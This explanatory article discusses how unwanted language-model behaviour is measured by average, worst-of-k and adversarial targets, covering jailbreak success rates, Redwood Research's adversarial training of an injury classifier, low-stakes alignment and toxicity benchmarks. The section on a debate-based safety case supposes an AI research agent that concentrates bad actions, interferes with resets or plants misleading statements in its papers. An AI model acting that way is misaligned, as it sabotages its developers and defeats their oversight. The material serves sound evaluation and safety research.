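# Average-case and worst-case targets for unwanted AI behavior

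## Three ways to count unwanted behavior

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each token at random from the likely candidates and favoring the more probable ones. The same request can therefore get different answers. This is harmless for most purposes, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to prevent behavior such as insulting a user, revealing a password or explaining how to make a poison gas, because a model that refuses ninety-nine times may comply on the hundredth.

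Developers and outside evaluators measure unwanted behavior by sending the model a set of requests and counting the failures. What they count depends on their target, which may be a low average failure rate, no failures in many answers to the same request, or no failures that a determined attacker can cause. The choice of target can decide which of two models looks better, because a model can match another on one target, do better on a second and do much worse on a third.

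### Requests, answers and judges

All three targets are based on the per-request failure probability, p(x). This is the probability that a single answer from the model to request x shows the unwanted behavior, as decided by a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model). It is defined for a fixed model and fixed settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is.

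Several papers use this quantity under different names. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query-risk, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) calls it the latent failure probability. It is latent because evaluators can't observe p(x) directly and have to estimate it from the proportion of failures they see.

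Strictly, p(x) is the chance that the automated judge flags an answer, so it measures the behavior only as accurately as the judge does. One of the two Broadwaters scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. About 81% of the answers that the judge flagged were failures by the human's scoring, and the judge caught 76% of the failures that the human found.

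### The three targets

The average-case target is the expected rate, the mean of p(x) over a stated distribution D of requests:

expected rate = E[p(x)], with x drawn from D.

An evaluator estimates the expected rate by drawing requests from D, taking an answer to each and reporting the share that fail. The number means little unless D is known. In the safety report released with GPT-5.6 (its system card), OpenAI gives error rates on conversations it picked because earlier models handled them poorly, and it warns that these rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The model's expected rate over everything its users type would be different, and presumably much lower.

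A max-over-samples target concerns the worst of k answers to the same request. One answer is clean with probability 1 − p(x). If the answers are independent, all k are clean with probability (1 − p(x))^k, and at least one fails with the probability that remains. Averaging over requests gives

chance of any failure in k = E[1 − (1 − p(x))^k], with x drawn from D.

Researchers who test models against harmful requests call the same quantity the attack success rate at k, or ASR@k. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define it as the expected share of harmful requests on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. In their version, each attempt may use a newly written prompt, so the chance that one attempt succeeds reflects randomness in both the prompt and the model's response.

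Some judges give a score, such as a toxicity score between 0 and 1, instead of a verdict. The graded form of the target is then the expected maximum score, which is the highest score among k answers to a request, averaged over requests. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reported both the graded and the yes-or-no form for toxic text. As *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, points out, neither form can decrease as k increases. A reported figure is therefore incomplete without its k.

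The adversarial worst case replaces the average over requests with a maximum:

adversarial worst case = max p(x), over all inputs x that the attacker can reach.

The worst-case figure depends on which inputs someone can reach. Someone with a chat window and an afternoon can reach fewer than someone with a copy of the model's weights and a cluster of computers. The contrast between average and worst case appeared in earlier work on image classifiers. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the expected risk, an average over the data, from the worst-case risk, the largest loss on any possible input. It notes that a model with a low expected risk can still perform arbitrarily badly on a particular input. Since nobody can search every possible image, the paper uses a compromise in which an attacker alters ordinary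 images within a small distance and the damage is averaged over them. Tests of jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold) often have a similar structure, in which the evaluator fixes a list of harmful requests and the attacker may reword each one.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose D consists of 1,000 equally likely requests. Model A fails 1% of the time on each request. Model B always fails on 10 of the requests and never fails on the other 990. Both models have an expected rate of 1%.

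If each model now answers every request 100 times, it gives 100,000 answers and fails about 1,000 times. Model A's failures are spread across all the requests, so the chance that a given request fails at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and about 634 of the 1,000 requests fail at some point. Model B's failures all occur on the same 10 requests, and the other 990 never fail. An evaluator who counts requests that ever fail would call B far safer.

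The reverse is true for an attacker who knows both models and has a single try. Every request has a 1% chance of succeeding against A, but the attacker can pick one of the ten that are certain to succeed against B.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rate | 1% | 1% |
| Requests with a failure in 10 answers | 9.6% | 1% |
| Requests with a failure in 100 answers | 63% | 1% |
| Attacker picks the request, one try | 1% | 100% |
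| Attacker picks the request, 100 tries | 63% | 100% |

The graded form behaves the same way. If the judge gives every failure a score of 0.9 and every other answer 0.1, the average score is 0.108 for both models. The expected maximum over 100 answers is about 0.61 for A and still 0.108 for B.

These two models are the extreme cases among all models with a 1% expected rate. A max-over-samples target counts several failures on the same request only once, so it is highest when failures are spread evenly across requests, as in A, and lowest when they are concentrated on as few requests as possible, as in B. (Formally, 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p, and the result follows from Jensen's inequality.) The order is reversed for an attacker with one try. A maximum cannot be lower than the mean, so A, with every p(x) equal to the mean, has the lowest possible worst case, and B has the highest.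 From the expected rate alone, we can conclude only that the chance of any failure in 100 answers is between 1% and 63%, and that the single-try worst case is between 1% and 100%.

The bottom row of the table shows that an attacker with enough tries also gets through A, with a 95% chance of success after about 300. The sample budget, the number of attempts an evaluation allows, therefore matters for the adversarial target too, and A's advantage there is against attackers who get few tries.

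The comparison also depends on what the attacker knows and wants. An attacker who knows that B has ten weak requests, but not which ones, and works through the 1,000 requests in random order will need about 91 tries on average to find one. A first success against A takes 100 tries on average, so the two models are nearly equal for this attacker. An attacker who wants the answer to one particular request, and can only resend it, has a 99% chance of never succeeding against B, because only ten of the 1,000 requests are weak, but a 63% chance of succeeding against A within 100 tries. B is more dangerous than A only when attackers can find the weak requests and those requests are useful to them.

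### Which request arrives, and which answer comes back

In an evaluation, both the request and the model's answer to it are subject to chance. Angell and colleagues describe these as two axes of safety evaluation and observe that most existing work varies the requests but samples only one or a few answers to each.

Statisticians can separate the two exactly. Score each answer 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. By the law of total variance, as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies it to language models,

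total variance = variance between requests + average variance between answers to the same request.

In the example, the total variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for both models. For A, it comes entirely from variation among answers to the same request, since p(x) is the same for every request, while for B it comes entirely from differences between requests, since each request has a fixed outcome. An evaluator has to ask the same thing more than once to distinguish the models. With only one answer to each request, drawn fresh from D each time, every result has a 1% chance of being a failure under either model, however much data the evaluator collects.

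The three targets can be read as different ways of handling these two sources. The expected rate averages over both requests and answers. A max-over-samples target averages over requests but takes the worst answer to each. The adversarial worst case takes the worst request and, for a single try, averages over the answers to it.

How far to trust a measured rate depends on the same split. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to one question as if they were separate questions. Suppose the 1,000 requests are a sample from a larger population, and an evaluator takes 100 answers to each. Pooling all 100,000 results gives a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points for either model, which is correct for A. For B, the hundredth answer to a request is always the same as the first, so the repeats add no information and the correct standard error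 is about 0.3 points. Wang adds, however, that if the evaluator cares only about those 1,000 requests, the variation between requests is no longer a source of error and only the variation between answers remains.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model give its most likely answer every time. Miller advises against this because it changes the behavior under study and can move variance from the answers to the requests or bias the score. For example, if Model A's failures are unlikely answers on every request, a test at temperature zero will show a failure rate of 0%, while users at the normal temperature will still see failures 1% of the time.

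Real models fall between A and B. Broadwater and Broadwater sent 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model with public weights. When they raised the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 150, the expected rate of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. For a second small model, Gemma 3n E4B, the rate stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

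If Qwen had failed 7.5% of the time on every prompt, as toy model A does, it would have failed at least once on about 1,840 prompts with 5 answers per prompt, and on practically all 5,694 with 150. If it had always failed on some prompts and never on the rest, as toy model B does, the count would have been about 430 with either number of answers. The observed counts suggest a mixture in which Qwen fails often on some prompts and only once in dozens or hundreds of answers on many others. On most prompts, it did not fail in 150 answers.

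Judge errors may cause part of the rise. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, independently each time. These errors barely change an expected rate of several percent. But if every answer to a request is harmless, the request still has a 9.5% chance of counting as a failure over 100 answers, and is almost certain to count as one over 10,000. Max-over-samples targets therefore need a more accurate judge than averages do, and the required accuracy increases with k.

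### What a clean test proves

Evaluators often see no failures, but the true expected failure rate, q, may still be above zero. In n independent trials, each with a new request from D and one answer, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

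Drug safety specialists call this bound the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The pharmacovigilance review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that the absence of a side effect among the patients studied does not show that the drug is free of it. After 3,000 clean answers from a language model, the bound is 0.1%, which allows up to 1,000 failures in a million requests. An evaluator would need 3 million clean answers to lower the bound to one failure in a million requests.

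The n in the formula has to count independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 clean answers came from only 30 requests, with 100 answers each. This test would almost certainly have found a bad answer from Model A. But it finds nothing in Model B if the 30 requests miss the ten bad ones, which happens about 74% of the time, even though B's true rate is ten times the 0.1% bound that n = 3,000 would give. For a claim about the expected rate, n is 30 in this test and the bound is close to 10%. Repeating a request does help the evaluator estimate p(x) for that request, but slowly, since 10,000 clean answers are still consistent with a p(x) of 0.03%. Angell and colleagues found requests for which the first harmful answer came only after 10,000 samples or more.

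Even with 3,000 different requests, the bound does not cover an adversary, because it limits the average of p(x) under D and an attacker does not draw from D. An expected rate of 0.1% could come from a model that fails 0.1% of the time on every request, or from one that fails every time on one request in a thousand. The bad requests can also be far rarer. If a model always fails on one in ten million of the requests in D, a test of 3,000 finds no failures 99.97% of the time, but an attacker who knows such a request succeeds on the first try. D may also leave out some inputs entirely, such as strings of odd characters that ordinary users would never type, and a sample from D gives no information about those.

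Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, begin with the point that inputs very rare in the training data can become much more likely when the distribution shifts, especially when an adversary causes the shift. Plain sampling gives little warning of this, because when the true probability is far below 1/n for n samples, the observed rate is almost always zero and the evaluator cannot tell 10^−10 from 10^−20. To get reliable values for probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, Wu and Hilton ran about 4 billion random inputs through toy models of one to four layers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which builds on their work, still treats that range as beyond what plain sampling can measure. OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that an absence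 of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Testing with attacks instead of ordinary requests helps, but it can't guarantee security. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) explains that the failing inputs a test finds give a lower bound on how many exist, while a security guarantee requires an upper bound. Establishing an upper bound takes verification, an argument that covers every input in some set. The tools surveyed in the paper could do this only for small neighborhoods around given inputs.

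Uesato and colleagues showed how wide the gap can be. One defense for image classifiers kept 75% accuracy under the attack its designers used, but fell to zero under a stronger one. The failing inputs still existed, but the defense had made them hard for one kind of search to find. Any one attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the adversarial worst case, and a report of a failed attack has to state who attacked, what access they had and how many tries they made.

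## When single errors are cheap and when they are not

Models A and B from the example above both fail on 1% of ordinary requests, but A fails occasionally on every request and B always fails on the same ten. If a failure wastes a minute of someone's time and does no other harm, the difference hardly matters. Over 100,000 answers spread evenly across the requests, either model wastes about 1,000 minutes, and a developer can reduce that by lowering the expected failure rate alone. But if a single failure could kill thousands of people, the developer can't rely on the average over 100,000 answers.

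In a 2021 essay on low-stakes alignment, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend), formalized the case in which single errors do little harm. He had written some years earlier about the case in which a single error can do serious harm, and he later proposed an experiment on it, which Redwood Research carried out.

### The low-stakes argument

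Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. What matters is the system's average behavior over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Choosing songs for a playlist is probably low-stakes. Indirect effects count too, so a situation is not low-stakes if a few decisions would let an AI system corrupt its own training or take control of resources away from people, even if each decision looks harmless when the system makes it.

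The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that the choice of output in one decision can change the total value of the outcome.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. By the time the system makes decision t + k, its developers have trained it on everything up to decision t.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is to keep the total loss within O(ρk√T), where O means "up to a constant factor." The loss is the gap between what the system achieves and what an aligned model of similar ability would achieve.

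Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers. A bad answer costs at most $10, and the shop retrains the model after every 100 conversations. If the constant factor is 1, the bound on the total loss over a million conversations is 10 × 100 × 1,000, or $1 million, which is $1 per conversation. Over 100 million conversations it is $10 million, or 10 cents per conversation. The bound per conversation shrinks because the total bound grows only with the square root of T, the number of conversations.

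The bound is useless for the first 10,000 conversations. A model that lost the full $10 every time would lose ρT in total, and ρk√T is smaller than that only when T exceeds k², which is 10,000 here. The bound is also useless when ρ is very large. If one bad decision could cost $1 billion, the bound for a million decisions would be $100 trillion.

### Why retraining handles new inputs

An expected rate describes one distribution of requests, and users may start sending different ones. When the shop launches a new product, customers ask about it, and the model may give wrong answers that no earlier test could have revealed. To prevent every such error, a developer would have to anticipate the questions. When the stakes are low, the developer can instead let the errors happen and train on them. The first 100 conversations cost at most $1,000 and give the developer examples of the new questions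 to train on. A few more rounds of retraining cost a few thousand dollars more.

The formal argument compares the real system with an aligned model one decision at a time. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system gives output y at step t and an aligned model makes every later decision. Let y_t be the real system's output at step t, and y*_t the output the aligned model would give. An aligned model acting from the start achieves U_1(y*_1), and the real system achieves U_T(y_T), where T is the last step.

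The key identity is U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t). Both sides describe the same history, in which the real system acts up to step t and the aligned model takes over. When we add up the differences for all T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T) = sum over t of [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

The total loss is therefore a sum of single-decision losses, none larger than ρ. Training on each decision as it arrives reduces these losses, and by a standard result in online learning theory, their sum grows at most on the order of √T under certain conditions. Christiano works through the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to behave basically the same way.

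This is why he wanted to isolate the low-stakes case. If retraining takes care of new inputs, the main difficulty left is finding a training objective that rewards the right behavior. One commenter on the essay welcomed the practical consequence that the objective only has to be good enough on the inputs that actually occur. Another pointed out a drawback. The training signal, rather than the model, now has to generalize far beyond the training data, because it has to score every new kind of situation correctly.

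### Errors that retraining leaves in place

The √T result holds for convex losses. A convex loss has no low points other than its minimum, so a training method that always moves downhill approaches the best solution. Neural network losses are not convex, and Christiano acknowledges that nobody can easily prove such a bound for them. He still expects something similar to hold, arguing that whatever stops training from finding the best model also limits the aligned model used for comparison. He argues that the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find.

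A reader objected that this may be the wrong comparison for someone deciding whether to deploy the system at all. The alternative may be human staff or a different kind of software, and either might do better than the best model this training method can produce. The objection seems right to me about deployment, but it doesn't affect the argument about adapting to new inputs.

The assumption that the objective is perfect matters more. Retraining corrects only the errors that somebody, or some automated judge, recognizes as errors. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add a term for the rest, where ε′ is the share of mistakes that remains even when training has succeeded:

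total loss within O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The new term grows in proportion to T, so the average loss no longer shrinks to zero. If 0.1% of the shop's conversations contain mistakes that its reviewers can't see, the new term is $1 million after 100 million conversations, a tenth of the first term. After 10 billion conversations the two terms are equal at $100 million each, and beyond that the new term is larger. The shop may keep losing up to a cent per conversation no matter how often it retrains.

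Harm of a cent per conversation is tolerable, but small harms can also add up to something nobody would have accepted. Christiano raises this problem himself, imagining a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people could not understand the combined effect of those steps. Every decision would be low-stakes, and retraining would not help, because no single step would look like a mistake.

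A later reviewer of the essay was more optimistic and thought existing techniques were good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved. But Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, apply the low-stakes argument to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and they say current techniques can't yet support a strong case.

Their agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. People may be unable to judge the research directly, so the developers train the model through debate, in which two copies argue about whether an answer is right and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The developers hope that this training, continued during deployment, keeps the share of bad actions below some ε.

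Buhl and colleagues then assume that each remaining bad action does as much damage as possible, as if the agent were an enemy exploiting its judges' blind spots. The company is safe if sabotage requires at least Z bad actions and the agent can't carry out that many in one run.

If errors are independent, a run of 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of at least one error and about a one in nine million chance of at least ten. The same error rate is therefore alarming if Z is 1 and reassuring if Z is 10. But an agent that deliberately concentrated its errors could behave perfectly in nine runs, take ten bad actions in the tenth, and still average 0.1%. The argument therefore works only if the error rate holds within every run, not just on average across runs.

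The resets are meant to stop the agent from accumulating errors across runs. Buhl and colleagues still worry that the agent might interfere with the resets, or slip subtly misleading but technically true statements into its papers over a long period. They say the argument fails if a single action can cause a catastrophe, because the remaining error rate is then too high and continued training can't be relied on to correct the agent before the harm occurs.

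### Looking for the worst case

Christiano had considered this harder case in a 2018 post on worst-case performance. He argued that a good average on the training distribution is not enough for powerful systems, which must also avoid failing too badly on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. He was more concerned about malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do harm, than about failures from incompetence.

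He saw three possible approaches. In adversarial training, an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the developers train the model on them. In verification, the developers try to prove that no bad input exists, but this requires a precise definition of what counts as bad. In transparency, they look inside the model for the reasoning that would lead to a failure.

The weakness of adversarial training is that the attacker may miss a failure. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. If the attacker finds the failures one after another, a year of searching turns up 23, and ten years only 27. Deployment exposes a model to far more situations than any test, so the 28th failure may still occur there.

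The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since proposed a plan that doesn't depend on finding an input that makes the model fail. ARC would build an estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, make it hold up against adversaries, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Methods like those Wu and Hilton tested on toy models are meant for this purpose, but the full plan still depends on tools that ARC is trying to develop.

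### Redwood's injury filter

In 2022, at Christiano's suggestion, the AI safety group Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a problem that reversed the low-stakes assumptions. People could easily tell whether an output was acceptable, but the researchers treated every unacceptable output as a catastrophe. The system had to be reliable on its own because checking each output in deployment would be too slow or expensive.

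In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a system three sentences of a story, and it had to add one more without introducing an injury or revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. An injury was anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death.

In Redwood's system, a language model trained on fan fiction proposed a sentence, and a much smaller classifier scored how likely it was to contain an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system threw the sentence away and tried again, up to 100 times. Developers now use classifiers in a similar role against catastrophic misuse, though Redwood's had only 304 million parameters and was trained on story excerpts labeled by people.

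The threshold is a compromise between preventing failures and preserving quality, since a filter that rejects everything never fails. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, scoring a tie as half a win, so a win rate of 50% would mean that filtering did not affect quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the filtered sentences' win rate stayed above 48%.

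This allowed them to be very strict. The final system rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, and in the final comparison people preferred the filtered sentences 49.4% of the time. The filter also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences in the test data, but this mattered little because the language model could easily write more. Ziegler and colleagues caution that other tasks may not allow such strict thresholds.

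On ordinary prompts, most of the reduction in injuries came from making the filter strict. About 2.4% of the unfiltered sentences contained an injury. Filtering with a classifier that had received no adversarial training cut the estimated rate roughly 800-fold, to 0.003%.

The researchers then attacked the classifier in three rounds, adding the successful attacks to its training data each time. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, then paraphrased these passages. In the last round, contractors rewrote injurious passages using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements to lower it.

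### Twice the search time, the same ordinary failure rate

Ziegler and colleagues estimated the expected rate at which the filter let injuries through on ordinary prompts. They also timed how long contractors needed to find a passage describing an injury that the filter missed.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary test text, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
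| Filtered sentences with an injury, ordinary prompts | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

The contractors' search time doubled, but the test detected no change in the ordinary failure rate. An evaluator who looked only at ordinary prompts would have concluded that months of adversarial training had achieved nothing, while the search times alone might have led an evaluator to assume that the filter had also become safer for ordinary users.

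The miss rate on ordinary passages may have fallen a little, but two misses per system are too few to tell. The researchers would have needed random samples of about 6 million filtered sentences from each system to have a good chance of distinguishing 0.0030% from 0.0022%. At Redwood's reported cost of about $10,000 for 30,000 labels, labeling those samples would have cost roughly $2 million per system. The lack of a large effect did not surprise Redwood, because the adversarial passages looked quite different from ordinary ones.

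The attack times measure how long people took to find a passage that fooled the classifier, which is narrower than the adversarial worst case. The classifier gives the same passage the same score each time, so a passage that fools it once will always fool it. Its highest failure probability over all possible passages was therefore 100% both before and after the training, and only the search time changed. The contractors could also write the final sentence themselves, which made their task easier than attacking the whole system, where the language model would have to produce that sentence. Redwood allowed this because it wanted the classifier to be reliable even in strange situations that its testers might not be able to construct in full.

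There was some evidence that the training had repaired real weaknesses. The final classifier caught most passages that had fooled earlier versions, and the passages that fooled it had usually fooled the earlier versions too. This suggests the remaining failures were mostly old ones that the contractors had not yet found.

Redwood also compared attacks with random testing. Finding one failure of the original filter by sampling ordinary prompts would take about 30,000 labeled examples and $10,000, whereas a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes and about $8. A reader pointed out that this comparison overstated the tool's benefit, since people looking for failures without it would also beat random sampling. The later timings support this, because 20 minutes without the tool would cost about $12 at the same hourly rate, so most of the saving came from searching deliberately.

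### The authors' correction

In the post announcing these results, Redwood presented them as progress toward preventing serious failures. A commenter asked whether the project had really worked. He had hoped that finding a failure would become many orders of magnitude harder. The difficulty had only doubled, which he said was probably the easiest doubling to get, and an attacker with the tool still needed less than half an hour. One of the researchers replied that he too had hoped for more and that the team had made more progress on attack than on defense.

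Redwood later added a note to the top of the post calling its tone "overly positive" given the "somewhat weak results." In a separate retrospective, the team said it had wanted a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but had fallen well short. Random sampling still found failures, adversarial training had not made them rarer, and some of the worst failures remained.

Most of the contractors' successful passages implied an injury indirectly, for example by hinting that a character had died earlier. But the paper also includes a blatant example, which one researcher needed only about an hour with the tool to write. In that passage, a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, and the classifier accepted it. After publication, a researcher found another blatant example in about 40 minutes. The contractors' times therefore reflect the kinds of failures that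 they in particular tended to find.

The retrospective traced part of the problem to the contractors' instructions, which required them to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious. Contractors therefore drifted toward borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The researchers had also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. The researchers suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of these attacks, without becoming more robust to others.

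A follow-up test supported the view that the classifier had learned little about injuries from the attacks. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it labeled more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages in the validation data as harmless, although most of them contained injuries. It could reject some such passages in actual use only because the cutoff there was much lower.

The team thought a larger model and better attacks might have changed the result, so it did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training can't work. It also doubted that the task represented the dangers it cared about well. A small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, whereas Christiano's malign failures require a capable model. The researchers thought a better test would use failures that only a competent system could produce, so that a model could easily avoid them if it tried.

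Another reader tried one of the blatant passages on GPT-3, which identified the death when prompted to go through the text step by step. The team was not surprised, because the researcher had built that passage to fool a different model. To compare the two models fairly, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tools and measure how long it took to find a failure.

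## Toxic text: scoring the worst of 25 samples

Two years before Redwood tried to build a filter that never let through a description of an injury, Gehman and colleagues studied offensive text from unfiltered models. They measured how bad the worst output gets when a model continues the same prompt many times. Their dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and its two scores became a standard test. Researchers still run it with the original 25 samples per prompt. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) did so to test a method of steering a model's text.

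### Prompts and scores

The prompts are the first halves of about 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues scored the sentences with Perspective API, a free tool from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, cut every sentence in half and scored the halves separately. Using a threshold of 0.5, they classified 21,744 prompts as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic.

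Toxic sentences are much more common in this set than on the web, where about 2% of documents in the same collection scored 0.5 or higher. An average over these prompts therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would see toxic text.

Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues dispute this reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026). Jigsaw normalized the scores on data that was half toxic, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of such texts in real traffic are toxic. The tool also seems less reliable on machine-written text. Three of the original researchers agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

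### The two scores

Each model continued each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens per continuation. The researchers reported both forms of the max-over-samples target with k = 25. They called the graded form expected maximum toxicity. They called the yes-or-no form toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.1 and one scores 0.8. The maximum is 0.8, so the prompt counts as toxic, although the average is 0.128.

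| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

Toxic prompts made toxic continuations more likely, but about half of the harmless prompts also led to at least one toxic continuation. Model size made little difference. GPT-3 was more than a thousand times as large as the GPT-2 model in the test but scored almost the same.

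These models are long obsolete, but the prompts still show differences between newer ones. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave 1,200 of the toxic prompts to chat models before and after further training on worked examples of reasoning. Under a neutral system prompt, the models' expected toxicity rose from about 18% to 42%. Developers may miss such changes. Kini and colleagues list the tests in developers' reports on their reasoning models and mark toxicity as missing from every report, including the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

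### How the budget sets the score

When judged by its highest toxicity score, the same model can look fairly mild or extremely toxic depending only on how many texts the evaluator collects. Gehman and colleagues had each of five models write 10,000 short texts with no prompt except a start marker. They then drew random groups of different sizes from these texts and recorded the highest score in each group. For GPT-2, the expected maximum was 0.44 in groups of 25 and 0.65 in groups of 100. Most of the models passed 0.9 within 1,000 texts.

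The toxicity probability also rises with the number of samples. Without a prompt, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic text in 33% of groups of 25. All these texts come from the same distribution, so the formula for k independent samples applies directly and gives a rate of about 1.6% per text. At that rate, the toxicity probability would be 15% with 10 samples and 80% with 100.

The share of prompts that produce at least one toxic output in 25 samples also depends on how the risk is spread among the prompts. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the GPT-2 test on part of the dataset with almost the same settings, but took only one continuation per prompt. Of those outputs, 4.2% reached the threshold. If every prompt carried that same risk, the share with a toxic output in 25 samples would be 1 − 0.958^25, or about 66%.

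Suppose instead that a tenth of the prompts produce toxic text 33% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. The average is still 4.2%, but the toxicity probability is much lower:

| Samples per prompt | All prompts at 4.2% | A tenth at 33%, the rest at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 35% | 18% |
| 25 | 66% | 30% |
| 100 | 99% | 67% |

As with model B in the first example, repeated failures on one prompt count only once. A prompt with a 33% risk yields about eight toxic continuations in 25 samples, which together count as one failure.

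Real prompts clearly differ in how likely they are to produce toxic text. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts, about 1% of the set, for which each of the five models produced at least one output scoring 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others were harmless but ended in an opening quotation mark or in a phrase like "full of", which invites an insult. Because prompts differ in this way, the 66% is an upper limit for a model with a 4.2% rate. GPT-2's original 48% on non-toxic prompts is below that limit, but this is weak confirmation because the replication used a different selection of prompts and a later version of Perspective.

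The choice of target also changes how good a defense looks. Surana and colleagues tested DExperts, which steers GPT-2's choice of each word using two other models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. It cut the share of toxic outputs on RealToxicityPrompts from 4.2% to zero. On prompts written to elicit subtler hate speech, 1.5% of outputs were toxic, which the paper reports as a safety rate of 98.5%. With 25 samples per prompt, up to 31% of those prompts could produce a toxic text. If the zero on RealToxicityPrompts came from 1,000 outputs, for example, the rule of three would still allow a toxicity rate of 0.3%, and up to 7% of prompts could then produce a toxic text in 25 samples.

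### Five, ten or 25 samples

In the original paper, Gehman and colleagues compared several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, and a method called PPLM had the lowest scores. But they took only 10 samples per prompt for PPLM and 25 for the other methods, which gave the others more chances to fail. They took fewer for PPLM because it adjusts the model's internal state while it writes, and so needed 14 seconds per output instead of 0.2. They noted in the caption of the results table that PPLM was tested on fewer prompts, but not that it had fewer samples per prompt.

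On non-toxic prompts, PPLM's toxicity probability was 17%. The runner-up, GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic text, had 23%. With 25 samples, PPLM's figure could be anywhere from 17%, if all its failures came from prompts that always fail, to 37%, if every prompt carried the same risk. The runner-up's 23% lies inside that range, so the published scores don't show which method was better. Converting a score from one number of samples to another requires knowing how the risk varies between prompts.

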